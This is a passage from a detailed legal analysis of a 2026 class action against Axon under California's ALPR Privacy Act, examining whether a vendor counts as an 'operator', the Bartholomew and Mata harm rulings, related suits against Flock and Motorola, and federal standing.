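The Act defines a public agency as "the state, any city, county, or city and county," and their subdivisions. Gibbs Mura, the drivers' law firm, takes this to mean California agencies only, which would rule out sharing with federal agents or police in Texas. The state's attorney general agrees and sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for sharing plate data with such agencies, Courthouse News reported. The wording mostly supports this reading, since "the state" plainly means California and the list doesn't mention the federal government, though it says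 "any city" rather than "any city in California."

The ban has exceptions for data hosting and towing. The hosting exception lets a police department store its records with a company such as Axon without illegally "sharing" them. The exception does not settle whether the host also has duties as an operator.

Section .55 places no equivalent ban on private companies selling plate data, but a private operator must disclose why and how it sells or shares the data and any restrictions on doing so. Digital Recognition Network, a Texas company with its own plate-scanning cameras, has sold vehicle location data to marketers, repossession companies and insurers, according to SFGATE (2024).

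Axon could therefore have violated section .51 even if section .55 doesn't apply to it. An agency that stored data with Axon would still have to obey the sharing ban.

### The right to sue

Under section .54, an individual "harmed by a violation" can sue a person who "knowingly caused the harm." The section gives unauthorized access and security breaches as examples but does not limit lawsuits to them. An earlier draft allowed suits against anyone who knowingly caused "that violation." The final wording may be harder for plaintiffs to satisfy, because a company could know that it had no policy without knowing that this would harm anyone. Courts are still deciding what counts as harm.

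A court may award actual damages of at least $2,500, plus punitive damages if the defendant willfully or recklessly disregarded the law. It may also award attorney's fees and order the defendant to change its practices, according to FindLaw. Without those fees, few lawyers could afford to sue a company for one driver's $2,500. McGuireWoods notes that drivers don't have to warn a business before suing, so a company may have no chance to post a policy first.

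The Act puts no state agency in charge of enforcement, yet private suits seem to have been rare in its first decade. In one suit, filed against Digital Recognition Network in 2021, a court certified a class of California drivers in September 2023, and by early 2024 the parties were preparing for a trial that May. The company denied wrongdoing. In December 2025, drivers filed a proposed class action over San Francisco's nearly 500 Flock cameras, according to Bloomberg Tax's *San Francisco Sued Over License Plate Cameras, Data Sharing* (2025).

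Few suits were filed, but some violations may have gone unchallenged. Drivers usually don't know which company or agency has recorded them, and a missing web page is easy to overlook. Lawyers also had little guidance on whether a missing policy was enough for a claim.

In February 2026, a California appeals court allowed a claim over a parking garage's lack of a plate-reader policy to proceed in *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts*. The law firm McGuireWoods has since seen a noticeable increase in proposed class actions and considers busy places such as hospitals and stores especially vulnerable to them. The Axon suit came nine months after the ruling.

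### Other claims the drivers could add

Section .54 lets plaintiffs seek its remedies along with those available under other laws. The drivers suing Axon may have done so. Gibbs Mura's suit against Flock also alleged violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to the firm's announcement.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. The law firm Orrick (2020) calls it a borrowing statute, because a plaintiff can use a violation of another law to prove the "unlawful" part. A violation of the ALPR Privacy Act could be used this way. But a private plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice, and can generally obtain only restitution and an injunction. Drivers who never paid Axon anything would find it hard to show such a loss.

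The California constitution also protects privacy, including against private companies. In *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994), the state supreme court required a plaintiff to show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion of that privacy. The defendant can respond that a competing interest, such as solving crimes, justified the invasion. A related common-law claim, intrusion upon seclusion, requires that the defendant intentionally intruded into a private matter in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive.

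Drivers will likely find the expectation of privacy the hardest element to prove. In October 2026, a Santa Clara County judge rejected a constitutional challenge to warrantless police searches of data from San Jose's more than 500 plate readers. The ruling followed an appellate decision that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). The drivers suing Axon could reply that months of stored locations reveal far more than a single sighting, a concern Senate staff raised in 2015. They may not need to win that argument for their claim under the ALPR Privacy Act, because the duty to publish a policy does not depend on whether drivers expected privacy.

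## Is Axon an operator under the law or only a supplier?

Police departments buy Axon's cameras, decide where to point them and search the results. Axon makes the cameras and hosts the software and the records. The ALPR Privacy Act puts most of its duties on whoever "operates" the system. If only the police operate it, Axon had no duty as an operator to publish a privacy policy, and the drivers' main claim fails. If Axon operates it too, a missing policy would violate section .51, and the next questions would be harm and damages.

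The drivers can accept that a police department is an operator and argue that Axon is one too. The Act covers "a person that operates an ALPR system," does not limit a system to one operator, and requires each operator to have its own policy.

Two California appeals courts have interpreted the Act this year, but neither decided whether a company operates a system by hosting records for its customers. *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts*, which the state supreme court declined to review in May, concerned a parking garage. The lawsuits and investigations that followed have targeted vendors as well as operators, according to McGuireWoods' *California's Automated License Plate Recognition Law Draws Increased Litigation Exposure* (2026). In *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network*, the court required drivers to show actual harm, according to the law firm Katten's *ALPR Update*.

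### Who does what

Axon's manuals, contracts and public statements divide the work roughly as follows.

| Part of the system | Police agency | Axon |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Buys them, chooses the locations, drives the patrol cars | Makes them and updates their software |
| Hotlists | Chooses the lists and responds to alerts | Provides the software that checks each plate |
| Database | Owns the records | Hosts the records and maintains the software |
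| Retention | Sets the period | Provides the automatic deletion |
| Searches | Decides who may search, and for which offenses | Provides the search tool, the limits on it and the log |
| Sharing | Invites partners and can remove them | Provides the sharing tool and excludes federal accounts |

Axon does most of the engineering, and the police make most of the choices that would matter to residents. The Act does not specify which kind of work counts as operating.

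### The drivers' case

The drivers' best argument is that whoever runs the database operates the system, because the law's definition of a system centers on a searchable database and not just on cameras.

This helps the drivers because the police plainly control the cameras. Many of the readings come from patrol cars, and it would be odd to say Axon operates a camera that an officer is driving around. But the officer doesn't run the database in any technical sense. Axon keeps it online and secure, and changes how it works.

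Axon's *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement* (2026), the standard contract it released in July, uses the statute's verb. It describes Axon's cloud services, which include storage, processing and retention, as "provided and operated by Axon." The wording isn't decisive, because the contract covers many products and Axon didn't write it to interpret a California statute. A contract from July 2026 also proves little about 2023. But Axon would have to explain how it can operate the services that contain the database without operating the database.

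An older contract, Axon's 2022 agreement with the city of Santa Ana, gave the company more control than the word "supplier" suggests. Axon chose the data centers and could send records to subcontractors for storage. It could also archive records that nobody had opened for six months, after which retrieving them might take up to 24 hours, and it could temporarily suspend the agency's access. These terms limited the agency's control over its records, but cloud companies commonly reserve such rights, and the terms don't show that Axon ever interfered with a police search.

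Axon told Kentucky lawmakers in September that agencies now select the cloud region where it stores their data. The terms may have changed since 2022, or the agency may pick the region while Axon picks the data centers within it. The drivers will want the contracts for every year the class covers, because the answer could differ from year to year.

The drivers could also cite one of Axon's privacy safeguards as evidence that the company itself decides who may see the data. In the Kentucky testimony, Axon described the agency as "the decision-maker on retention, access, sharing, and disclosure," but it also said that federal accounts "are excluded from ALPR sharing entirely." A police chief therefore couldn't use Axon's sharing tool to give federal agents standing access. That restriction is sensible in California, where the attorney general reads state law as already barring such sharing,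 but it is still Axon's decision.

Finally, an operator must secure the data and record each search, duties that a police department would find hard to carry out without its vendor. The department can control its passwords and accounts, but it depends on Axon to fix a flaw in the search software or to make the log save the reason for a search. If Axon isn't an operator, the company best placed to protect the records may have no duty under the Act to do so. Axon could answer that an agency can demand good security in its contract, as software buyers routinely do. That would protect drivers only if the agency negotiated well and enforced the terms, and drivers who aren't parties to the contract would usually have no right to enforce it.

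### Axon's case

Axon had not responded to the suit when the first reports appeared. The facts below come from Axon's own documents, but the arguments about the word "operator" are ones Axon could make but has not yet made publicly.

Axon's chief legal officer, Isaiah Fields, set out the company's general position in the Kentucky testimony, two months before the suit. He wrote that the agency "owns and controls the data it collects" and that Axon is "a processor and custodian of the data on the agency's behalf." Axon passes subpoenas and public records requests for plate data to the agency, which decides how to respond.

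The company's contracts in California take the same approach. In one agreement with Santa Ana, Axon accepted that "Agency controls and owns all right, title, and interest in Agency Content" and that the agency is "solely responsible for uploading, sharing, managing, and deleting" it. Axon's 2022 *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement for Agency* defines Agency Content broadly, including data "ingested by, or created in" Axon's cloud services within the agency's "tenant," its own walled-off part of the system. Plate readings almost certainly qualify. The definition leaves out what Axon calls "Non-Content Data," such as settings and information about how the agency uses its account and devices, so the ownership clause does not cover that information.

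Axon wrote these terms before the lawsuit, so they are more credible than a division of labor invented for court. They also carry more weight if agencies actually choose the retention period and the sharing partners. But the terms are strongest on ownership, and the question under the Act is who operates the system. An operator need not be an owner, just as a bus company can operate leased buses. Axon and a police department also cannot agree to remove a duty that a statute places on one of them for the benefit of drivers.

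Axon's labels for itself may not help it much either. "Processor" comes from European privacy law, which separates a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who handles the data for the controller. The ALPR Privacy Act makes no such distinction. "Custodian" could even hurt Axon, because an operator's policy must give the title of the custodian or owner of the system. Axon can reply that it called itself custodian of the *data*, not the system, but the drivers would then note that an end-user's policy must name the custodian or owner of the data.

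The required contents of the policy give Axon a stronger argument. An operator has to state the authorized uses of the system, the job titles of authorized users and how long it will keep the data. The police decide most of this. If one city keeps readings for 30 days and another for a year, Axon can't give a single retention period, and it would be strange for a company to state the authorized purposes of a police investigation. These requirements make more sense if the legislature was thinking of the body that runs the surveillance program.

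Axon could still have published a policy that stated that each agency sets its own retention period and explained which Axon employees can open records during a support request, how the company secures the data and what happens to records when a contract ends. Drivers can't learn all of that from a police department's policy. The difficulty of writing one policy for many agencies is a reason to doubt that the legislature had vendors in mind, but it doesn't make compliance impossible.

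The Act's history also favors Axon. Legislators removed the words "stores or maintains ALPR information" from the definition of an operator before passing the bill, and courts are often reluctant to read deleted language back into a law. Axon can argue that hosting is just storage and maintenance. The drivers would have to show that Axon does more, and they can point to its software, which checks plates against hotlists, runs searches, enforces permissions and connects agencies to one another.

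Amazon supplies the servers for Fusus, but few people would say that it operates a police plate reader, so the term "operator" needs a limit. Axon would presumably draw the line between the agency and all of its suppliers. The drivers would draw it between Amazon, which rents out general-purpose computing, and Axon, which built a product for searching license plates and keeps it running. The drivers' line fits better with a definition that centers on a searchable database. Axon's line is easier to apply and fits better with the deleted words.

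On this evidence, the drivers have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss on the operator question. They can plausibly allege that Axon runs the database, and the judge would have to accept their factual allegations about who controls what. Axon's chances should improve later if internal records and testimony show that its staff only keep the service running and make no choices about the data. The judge could also treat the operator question as one of law and decide it early, and then Axon's best argument would probably be the deleted words.

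### Could Axon be an end-user instead?

If Axon is not an operator, the drivers could argue that it is an end-user because it accesses or uses the system. Section .53 requires end-users to publish a policy too, so the same missing policy page could violate that section instead.

There is some evidence that Axon has access. Its employees can see an agency's records during a support request, and the software behind its optional improvement program presumably has to process a whole plate to extract half of it. The program is also meant to improve Axon's own products, so it is easier to describe as use by Axon than ordinary hosting is.

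This theory would probably produce a much smaller case. Support requests may involve few records, and the improvement program covers only agencies that have joined. A driver recorded by a department that never joined or asked for support would have a weak claim that Axon used the data. The drivers could argue that hosting is itself a form of use, which would restore the larger group but blur the Act's distinction between running a system and using one.

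An exception in the Act could defeat the theory, although Axon has not publicly relied on it. The definition of an end-user excludes private bodies that are allowed to receive motor vehicle records under a federal statute, the Driver's Privacy Protection Act. That statute permits disclosure to a private company carrying out a government agency's functions on its behalf, which closely matches how Axon describes its relationship with the police.

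The drivers might reply that Axon acts for itself when it improves its products. That is a fair point about the program, but the exception covers the person who may receive the records and does not clearly depend on how that person uses them each time. The exception doesn't apply to operators, so the drivers would be unwise to rely mainly on the end-user theory.

### The suits against Flock

Flock has faced a lawsuit over similar questions since February 2026, when Daniel Javorsky and Anthony Mayor sued it in San Francisco Superior Court (*Class Action Complaint for Damages*, 2026). They alleged that federal and out-of-state agencies could search data from cameras in California. According to Courthouse News' *California drivers accuse Flock Safety of sharing data*, they claimed this access continued even after Flock removed California agencies from National Lookup, its nationwide search tool.

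Daily Journal's *Privacy claims target nationwide access to California surveillance network* (2026) reported that the case moved to federal court in March. According to Gibbs Mura, a judge then joined it with two similar suits as *In re Flock Safety ALPR Litigation*, No. 3:26-cv-02375, in the Northern District of California.

The consolidated case against Flock is mainly about sharing, but it includes a claim about disclosure. Bursor & Fisher (2026), one of the firms representing the drivers, describes Flock as "a vendor and operator" that shared data without a compliant privacy policy. The drivers suing Axon also need the two roles to be compatible. But this is the plaintiffs' position, and no court adopted it in the rulings that the firm and the press have reported.

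Flock's public defense resembles Axon's. In an email to California police agencies in February, Flock Safety (2026) called it a "bedrock principle" that customers "own and control the data." It added that customers choose their sharing settings, which it had upgraded between March and June 2025. Flock wrote the email for customers worried about breaking the law, and its lawyers may argue something different in court. But if customers controlled all sharing, Flock could say that they were responsible for any illegal disclosure.

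According to Gibbs Mura, police in Mountain View say that Flock, not the department, turned on access for out-of-state agencies. If so, the statement that customers control the data was wrong in at least one important case. Flock is also more legally exposed than Axon on the hardware, because it generally keeps ownership of its cameras and provides them as part of a subscription.

In the main ruling reported so far, Judge Vince Chhabria chose Bursor & Fisher and Edelson on June 25 to lead the drivers' side because of their experience with plate-reader cases. Gibbs Mura and another firm had objected, according to Daily Journal's *Judge picks Bursor, Edelson to lead Flock privacy litigation* (2026). About five months into the consolidated case, its docket had 59 entries, but Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground* mentioned no decision on a motion to dismiss. Later coverage,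 up to early December, doesn't report one either.

On November 25, Gibbs Mura filed a new suit in state court, in Alameda County, for Javorsky and four other drivers, according to Richards (2026), in *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE*. Three of the suit's seven claims fall under the ALPR Privacy Act and concern Flock's security, privacy policy and search records. The duty to keep search records applies only to operators, so the judge may have to decide whether Flock is one. The other claims are invasion of privacy under the state constitution, unfair competition, negligence and intrusion upon seclusion. Several of these could survive even if Flock is not an operator.

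The new complaint alleges that in April 2025 the California Highway Patrol ran a search for Immigration and Customs Enforcement that reached the databases of 845 California agencies. Flock can blame the officer who ran that search and the agencies that had opened their data to the Highway Patrol. It would have more trouble blaming others for the US Border Patrol's access, because the complaint alleges that Flock itself provided an account under a May 2025 agreement.

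The drivers also criticize Flock for not requiring multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, until August 2026. If Flock could impose that rule on every customer, it had power over the system's security. Axon's testimony is more favorable to Axon because it describes multi-factor authentication as something the agency configures. But the drivers could argue that leaving this choice to customers is also a design decision.

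### The suit against Motorola

Drivers sued Motorola Solutions on May 27, 2026, in *Rojas v. Motorola Solutions*. They accused the company of letting federal and out-of-state agencies obtain records of where cars had been, without telling drivers or asking their permission, according to *Class Action Lawsuit Claims Motorola Solutions License Plate Readers Violate California Privacy*, a ClassAction.org summary. *Motorola targeted with class action over license plate reader cameras* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that the federal agencies included immigration authorities.

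On July 16 Gibbs Mura filed an amended complaint against Motorola and its subsidiary Vigilant. It alleges that the companies knowingly helped agencies share data illegally across state lines, had an inadequate privacy policy and profited from drivers' information. Vigilant runs the VehicleManager platform, which Gibbs Mura describes as a centralized database that lets police customers retrieve the data.

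The word "knowingly" matters in that accusation because the Act makes a person liable only for knowingly causing harm, so proving that a company ran a database would not be enough. The drivers suing Motorola would try to show that it knew its customers were sharing data unlawfully and kept helping them. Those suing Axon would need other proof of knowledge, since the reported claims against it don't include illegal sharing.

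Gibbs Mura's account includes no response from Motorola and reports no ruling on a motion to dismiss. Motorola could argue, as Flock and Axon do outside court, that police departments control their own data. This defense may be harder for Vigilant than for Axon, because Vigilant already had its huge private collection of scans in 2015. A company that assembles such a collection fits the ordinary meaning of "operator" better than one that only hosts what its police customers record. But that example is old, and a court would need to know how VehicleManager works today and whose data it contains.

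The Motorola complaint may also show why alleging an "inadequate" policy differs from alleging that none exists. A company that publishes a policy under the Act has acted as if the Act might apply to it, although it can still deny being an operator, as FlashParking did. Axon allegedly published no such policy. That makes the violation simpler to prove if Axon is an operator, but the drivers also lack a document in which Axon appears to accept that role.

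### How far a ruling on Flock or Motorola would help against Axon

The complaint against Axon, as Stenlund reports it, is mainly about missing disclosure, while the suits against Flock and Motorola are mainly about sharing data with federal and out-of-state agencies. Axon's stricter sharing settings may be one reason for the difference.

That makes the Axon suit easier to understand but gives the drivers less evidence that Axon is an operator. Drivers suing Flock can point to specific acts, such as switching on outside access without a department's approval, while those suing Axon have to show that the ordinary work of hosting and running a plate database is enough to make a company an operator.

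A decision against Flock would therefore help the drivers only if its reasoning also applied to Axon. If Judge Chhabria found that Flock was an operator because it had overridden its customers' sharing settings, Axon could reply that its own system prevents sharing unless the agency acts, and the drivers would need evidence to the contrary. If the judge instead found that Flock was an operator because it maintained the searchable database, Axon would find it much harder to distinguish itself. A ruling for Flock on the ground that vendors are never operators would badly damage the case against Axon, while one based on a weakness in the Flock complaint might have no effect.

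Even a broad ruling in the Flock case would not bind the judge handling Axon's, because federal trial judges don't have to follow one another's decisions, though they may find the reasoning persuasive. On questions of California law, they generally follow the state's appeals courts unless they have good reason to think the state supreme court would disagree. The new case in Alameda County could produce an appellate ruling on when a vendor is an operator, but probably not before the judge in the Axon case has to decide.

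## Is a missing privacy policy enough of an injury to sue?

The drivers could lose even if the court agrees that Axon operates a plate-reader system and had no policy for it. Section .54 of the ALPR Privacy Act lets an individual sue only if "harmed by a violation," and a missing web page doesn't usually cost a driver money or lead to an arrest. Two California appeals courts considered this year what counts as harm and reached opposite results on different facts. The drivers also chose to sue in federal court, where the US Constitution separately requires an injury.

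### The garage without a policy

*Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts* began in February 2024, when a driver sued the owner of a San Francisco medical-center garage in state court for allegedly scanning his license plate when he parked there, according to 860 AM The Answer's *License plate scans could rev up class actions vs CA parking garages*. He alleged that Parking Concepts had no public policy on plate data. The trial court dismissed the claim because he had not alleged any harm, according to *No Policy, No Problem?*, an alert for businesses from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon.

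The Court of Appeal for the First District, which includes San Francisco, revived the claim on February 5, 2026. It held that the garage's cameras and software were an ALPR system. The court accepted that a plaintiff needs "harm beyond a mere statutory violation," a phrase that Katten quotes, but found such harm because the lack of a policy had kept information from the driver.

The court reasoned that the Act leaves operators largely free to decide what to do with plate data. In exchange, drivers have "the right to know which entities are collecting their ALPR data," as quoted in LexBlog's *Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) Technology* (2026), and how those entities use and maintain it. Collecting the data without a public policy takes that right away, and the court held that this loss is a harm.

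The harm the court found is distinct from the violation itself, because a company can violate the Act without causing that harm. For example, a garage with no policy violates the Act even if it has never recorded a particular driver, but that driver has lost nothing. Likewise, a company with a good policy violates the Act if it fails to log one search, but drivers still know its rules. Fisher Phillips' *California Court Finds Harm in Collection and Use of License Plate Information* describes the missing policy as a harm "in and of itself," which is slightly too broad, because the court found harm in the combination of a missing policy and the collection of the person's data.

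Under the ruling, Bartholomew's allegations were sufficient for the case to continue, but he still has to prove them. On May 13, the California Supreme Court declined to review the decision. This left it in force but did not mean the justices agreed with it.

### The suits that followed

The law firm Manatt soon warned businesses in *The Next Wave of California Privacy Class Actions* that drivers no longer had to prove an economic loss to seek $2,500 each. At that rate, a garage that had scanned the plates of 10,000 customers without a privacy policy could face a $25 million claim.

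Since the ruling, plaintiffs' lawyers have sued or investigated shopping malls, hotels, office parks and medical centers, and have advertised for drivers willing to sue, McGuireWoods reports. The law firm warns that even a business with a single camera may be covered. Other defendants include grocery chains and residential communities, according to Manatt's *Reading the Fine Print*, and many never thought of themselves as operating surveillance technology. A garage, for example, may have bought plate readers just to replace paper tickets.

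Drivers have also sued Motive Technologies, which sells software and dashboard cameras to companies with truck fleets, accusing it of secretly running a plate surveillance network, according to Law360's *Tech Co.'s 'Mass Surveillance' Tracks U.S. Drivers, Suit Says*. Motive may be a closer comparison for Axon than a garage is, because its customers drive the vehicles that carry the cameras. Its case could therefore raise the same question about whether the supplier is an operator.

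*Bartholomew* did not cause all the year's litigation over plate readers. In June, the radio station Cities 92.9 counted at least five major class actions, mainly against Flock. Some of those plaintiffs rely on the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches regardless of whether a company posted a privacy policy.

### The database company with a policy

Guillermo Mata's case against Digital Recognition Network (DRN), a Texas company that sells vehicle location data, slowed the wave of lawsuits. He sued in May 2021, before *Bartholomew* began. DRN's system held more than nine billion images, according to Manatt.

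DRN admitted recording Mata's plate at least 15 times. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California* (Cagle, Snow and colleagues, 2025) reports that his lawyers counted more than 50 scans of his two vehicles and said these revealed his home address, his work pattern and where his wife received medical treatment. The difference didn't affect the outcome, because nobody disputed that DRN had recorded his plate.

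Unlike the garage, DRN had adopted a policy, in late 2015, that covered all seven required subjects, and its home page linked to it. Mata argued that the link was not conspicuous and that DRN had written the policy only to "maintain the appearance of adhering" to the law, without intending to follow it.

He had little evidence of any further injury. Manatt reports that he had suffered no identity theft, stalking or lost wages, and that only his own lawyers had looked up his data, with his permission. He had not visited DRN's website to read the policy before he sued. He described his injury as a "collection-based invasion of privacy." The trial court, which had earlier certified a class, ruled for DRN in 2024.

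The Court of Appeal for the Fourth District, which includes San Diego, affirmed that decision on July 20, 2026. The three judges ruled unanimously and published their opinion, making it a precedent, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Plaintiffs Must Show Actual Harm Under California's License Plate Scanner Law* (2026). They held that a driver's belief that the data collection had invaded his privacy was not enough of an injury to sue.

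*California Court Clarifies Standing Under the States ALPR Law* (Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass, 2026) explains that the judges read section .54 as requiring harm beyond the violation itself, because the section refers separately to a violation and to a person harmed by it. The section's examples are unauthorized access, unauthorized use and a security breach, all of which involve more than noncompliance. The judges also relied on two legislative reports, one about people harmed by the improper use of plate data and the other about people whose data was unlawfully disclosed.

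The $2,500 minimum was the hardest provision to reconcile with this interpretation. Legislatures normally set a fixed sum because a loss is hard to measure, as with lost privacy. The judges accepted that harm need not have a dollar value, but they didn't think the minimum allowed people to sue over an injury as abstract as Mata's.

The examples and reports are only moderately persuasive, because the Act doesn't limit harm to its examples and a legislative report that describes a typical lawsuit doesn't necessarily exclude others. The argument from the word "by" is stronger, because an operator with a compliant policy may lawfully photograph every passing car. If DRN had moved its link to the top of the page and believed everything in its policy, it could have taken the same pictures of Mata's cars. The violations he alleged therefore didn't obviously cause the injury he described.

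The judges did not decide whether DRN had broken the Act. But they doubted that a company that followed the Act's literal terms could violate it just by being insincere.

### Can collection itself be the harm?

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged the appeals court to rule for Mata. In their brief, Cagle and colleagues argued that people lose control over their information when a company collects it, and that the worst consequences come later. They cited police officers who had used plate readers to stalk romantic partners, and Texas authorities who had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman they said had given herself an abortion. They wrote that "compliance is cold comfort" after such harm, so people should not have to wait for it to happen before suing.

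The brief also relied on the state constitution. A Senate analysis of SB 34 described the bill as building on the constitutional right to privacy. California voters added that right in 1972, partly to stop governments and businesses from "collecting and stockpiling unnecessary information about us." Courts applying it have treated the collection of information as an injury, and the brief argued that "harm" in the Act should have the same meaning.

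There is a good case that mass collection is harmful, but a weaker one that SB 34 treats it that way. The legislature considered limits on what operators could keep and passed the law without them. If every scan were enough of an injury to sue, a company with one minor omission in its policy might owe at least $2,500 to every driver it had recorded. The *Mata* ruling avoids that result, but it has a real drawback. Drivers can sue under either interpretation if someone has misused their records, but they rarely find out who has searched for them.

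On September 10, the same organizations supported a petition for the California Supreme Court to review *Mata*, King reports. The court normally has 60 days to decide whether to take a case and can extend that to 90, so it would decide in October or November. King's post and the law firms' analyses of *Mata* were published before then.

If the court takes the case, the *Mata* opinion will not be binding during review, though judges may still find it persuasive. A decision could easily take more than a year. If the court declines, *Mata* and *Bartholomew* will both remain precedents, despite the tension between them.

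### A policy with gaps

Neither ruling decided whether publishing a policy that leaves out something the Act requires also causes harm. In footnote 10 of *Bartholomew*, the court expresses "no opinion" on the question. The *Mata* judges did not need to answer it either, because DRN's policy covered every required subject.

| What the operator has published | Can a recorded driver with no other injury sue under the Act? |
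|---|---|
| No policy | Yes, under *Bartholomew* |
| A policy that omits required items | Undecided |
| A policy that covers every required item | No, under *Mata* |

Law firms disagree about the middle row. Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass tells businesses that once they have conspicuously posted a written policy, a plaintiff must show a separate harm. Katten considers the question open. Katten is right that the courts have not decided it, although the *Mata* judges' general approach suggests they would side with the business.

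The reasoning in *Bartholomew* suggests that whether a driver can sue should depend on what the policy omits. If it omits how long the company keeps plate data, a driver cannot tell whether the record of a visit to a clinic will be deleted in a month or kept for ten years. The right to know is supposed to cover that kind of information. The driver loses much less if the policy omits only a description of employee training. A court could therefore find harm in the first case but not in the second.

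This approach would be harder to apply than a simple rule, and businesses would face lawsuits over which omissions are serious. But if any policy were enough, a company could get around *Bartholomew* by posting a single sentence saying it values privacy. The suit over Home Depot's allegedly incomplete policy could force a court to choose.

### Which kind of case is Axon's?

The drivers say Axon had no policy, which would put it in the first row. If that is true and Axon is an operator, *Bartholomew* supports their claim and *Mata* does not directly bar it.

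Axon had published a good deal about its cameras before the suit. Its manuals and testimony cover retention, sharing, encryption and search logs, and its contracts refer customers to a general privacy policy for its cloud services. Axon could argue that these documents together gave drivers most of the information the Act requires.

That probably wouldn't amount to a full policy. Drivers should not have to find a camera manual and a letter to Kentucky legislators to learn who holds records of their trips. A general cloud policy is also unlikely to cover all seven subjects that California requires for plate readers. But if it covers plate data at all, Axon can argue that its policy was incomplete rather than missing. That would move the case into the middle row, where no appellate decision clearly helps the drivers.

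Axon could also argue, as the garage could not, that drivers already had the information that *Bartholomew* protects. California police departments must publish their own plate-reader policies, so a driver may have been able to read how long a department kept its data and with whom it shared the records. The drivers would answer that a police policy need not explain what Axon's employees can see, and that the court recognized a right to know *which entities* collect the data. Their answer is stronger for departments whose policies never mention Axon. Some departments may also have failed to post a policy, which could weaken Axon's defense in those cities.

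The rulings also affect how hard it is to prove that Axon "knowingly caused the harm," as section .54 requires. If the harm is the loss of information, a company that knows it collected plate data without publishing a policy is close to knowing that it caused the harm. Axon could still argue that it honestly believed the duty belonged to the police. If drivers must show a further injury, they would presumably also have to prove that Axon knew about that injury, which would be much harder.

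### How would a federal judge choose between the rulings?

The California Supreme Court has not interpreted "harmed" in the Act, so a federal judge would have to predict its interpretation, mainly from the appeals courts' published decisions.

When appeals courts conflict, no rule requires the judge to prefer the newer decision or the one from the local appeals district, so *Bartholomew* doesn't automatically take priority just because the Axon suit is in San Francisco. The judge would compare how well each court dealt with the Act's wording, purpose and history. State trial judges must normally follow any published appellate decision, wherever in California it comes from, but they too may choose when two conflict.

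The two rulings may conflict less than Manatt's term "appellate split" suggests. Their reasoning differs, but their results are compatible. The *Mata* judges were skeptical of the right to know but distinguished *Bartholomew* because the garage in that case had posted no policy at all, as explained in McGuireWoods' *California Court Rules Automated License Plate Recognition Law Requires Actual Harm* (2026). *Bartholomew* is still the only appellate decision that addresses a company with no policy.

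Axon would have to persuade the judge that the supreme court would reject it. The company could rely on the skepticism in *Mata* and on an older federal decision, *Navarro v. Data* (2022), that also required actual harm. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *From "Right to Know" To "Show Me The Harm"* predicts that cases after *Mata* will depend on whether policy-related violations are enough by themselves. The drivers could reply that section .54, which requires only harm, would specify a financial loss if one were required, as the Unfair Competition Law does.

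The drivers probably have the stronger argument if Axon really had no policy. One appellate court has decided the question in their favor, and another has only expressed doubts. The trial judge could not ask the California Supreme Court for an answer, because that court does not take such questions from federal trial courts. It does take them from federal appeals courts, so the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, could ask if the case reached it.

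### The separate federal test

Before applying either state ruling, the judge must find that the drivers have standing under Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to actual disputes. To have standing, a plaintiff must have a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a court can remedy. A state legislature can create a right to sue in its own courts, but it can't make every violation of that right a concrete injury under Article III.

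The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021. The credit bureau TransUnion had placed alerts on people's files saying that their names potentially matched names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 class members to other businesses, and the Court held that those people had suffered a concrete injury similar to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it, so the Court held that they had no standing to sue over the alerts.

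A concrete injury doesn't have to be physical or financial. The Court asks whether it closely resembles a harm for which American courts have traditionally allowed people to sue, such as the disclosure of private information or intrusion upon seclusion. An Axon driver whose plate no officer ever searched is in a similar position to the 6,332 credit bureau plaintiffs whose records stayed in a database, which is unfavorable for the drivers. The comparison isn't perfect, because those plaintiffs complained about a false label that nobody had read, while the drivers say that gathering the information was itself an invasion.

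*Popa v. Microsoft*, a Ninth Circuit decision from August 2025, shows how closely judges now examine such claims. Ashley Popa visited a pet supply store's website, where Microsoft software recorded her clicks and mouse movements. She argued that this resembled traditional invasions of privacy. The court disagreed because she had not identified any embarrassing, invasive or otherwise private information the software collected. The judges compared the recording to a store clerk watching which aisles shoppers visit.

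Axon would argue that a license plate on a public road is no more private than a customer in a pet store. That argument is convincing for a single reading, but much less so for hundreds of readings over several months. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court recognized a privacy interest in long records of a phone's location, even though the owner had traveled in public. But the Court also said its decision did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras, and a phone produces a far more complete record than a few roadside cameras.

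The Ninth Circuit has been more receptive to suits over biometric data. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the court let users sue over face templates that Facebook had allegedly created without consent and without a public policy on how long it would keep them. The court asks whether the law protects a concrete interest, and then whether the violation harmed that interest or created a material risk of harm. However, *Patel* came before *TransUnion* and involved faces, which are harder to change than license plates.

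A federal judge has already applied the *Patel* test to the ALPR Privacy Act, in Mata's case. DRN had moved the suit from state to federal court in August 2021. The following March, Judge Janis Sammartino (2022), in *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network, Inc*, dismissed the complaint for lack of standing but allowed Mata to amend it. The judge considered the harm speculative. Mata had alleged that the scans "allowed DRN to identify" where he worked and spent his free time, but not that DRN had used them to find out. He was concerned that DRN might have told others, but didn't allege that it had.

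The judge did think DRN could plausibly have violated the requirement to post its policy "conspicuously." To find the policy, a visitor had to scroll to the bottom of the home page, accept a notice about cookies and spot a link in small type. Mata could therefore allege a plausible violation and still lack the injury needed to sue in federal court, and the Axon drivers could end up in the same position.

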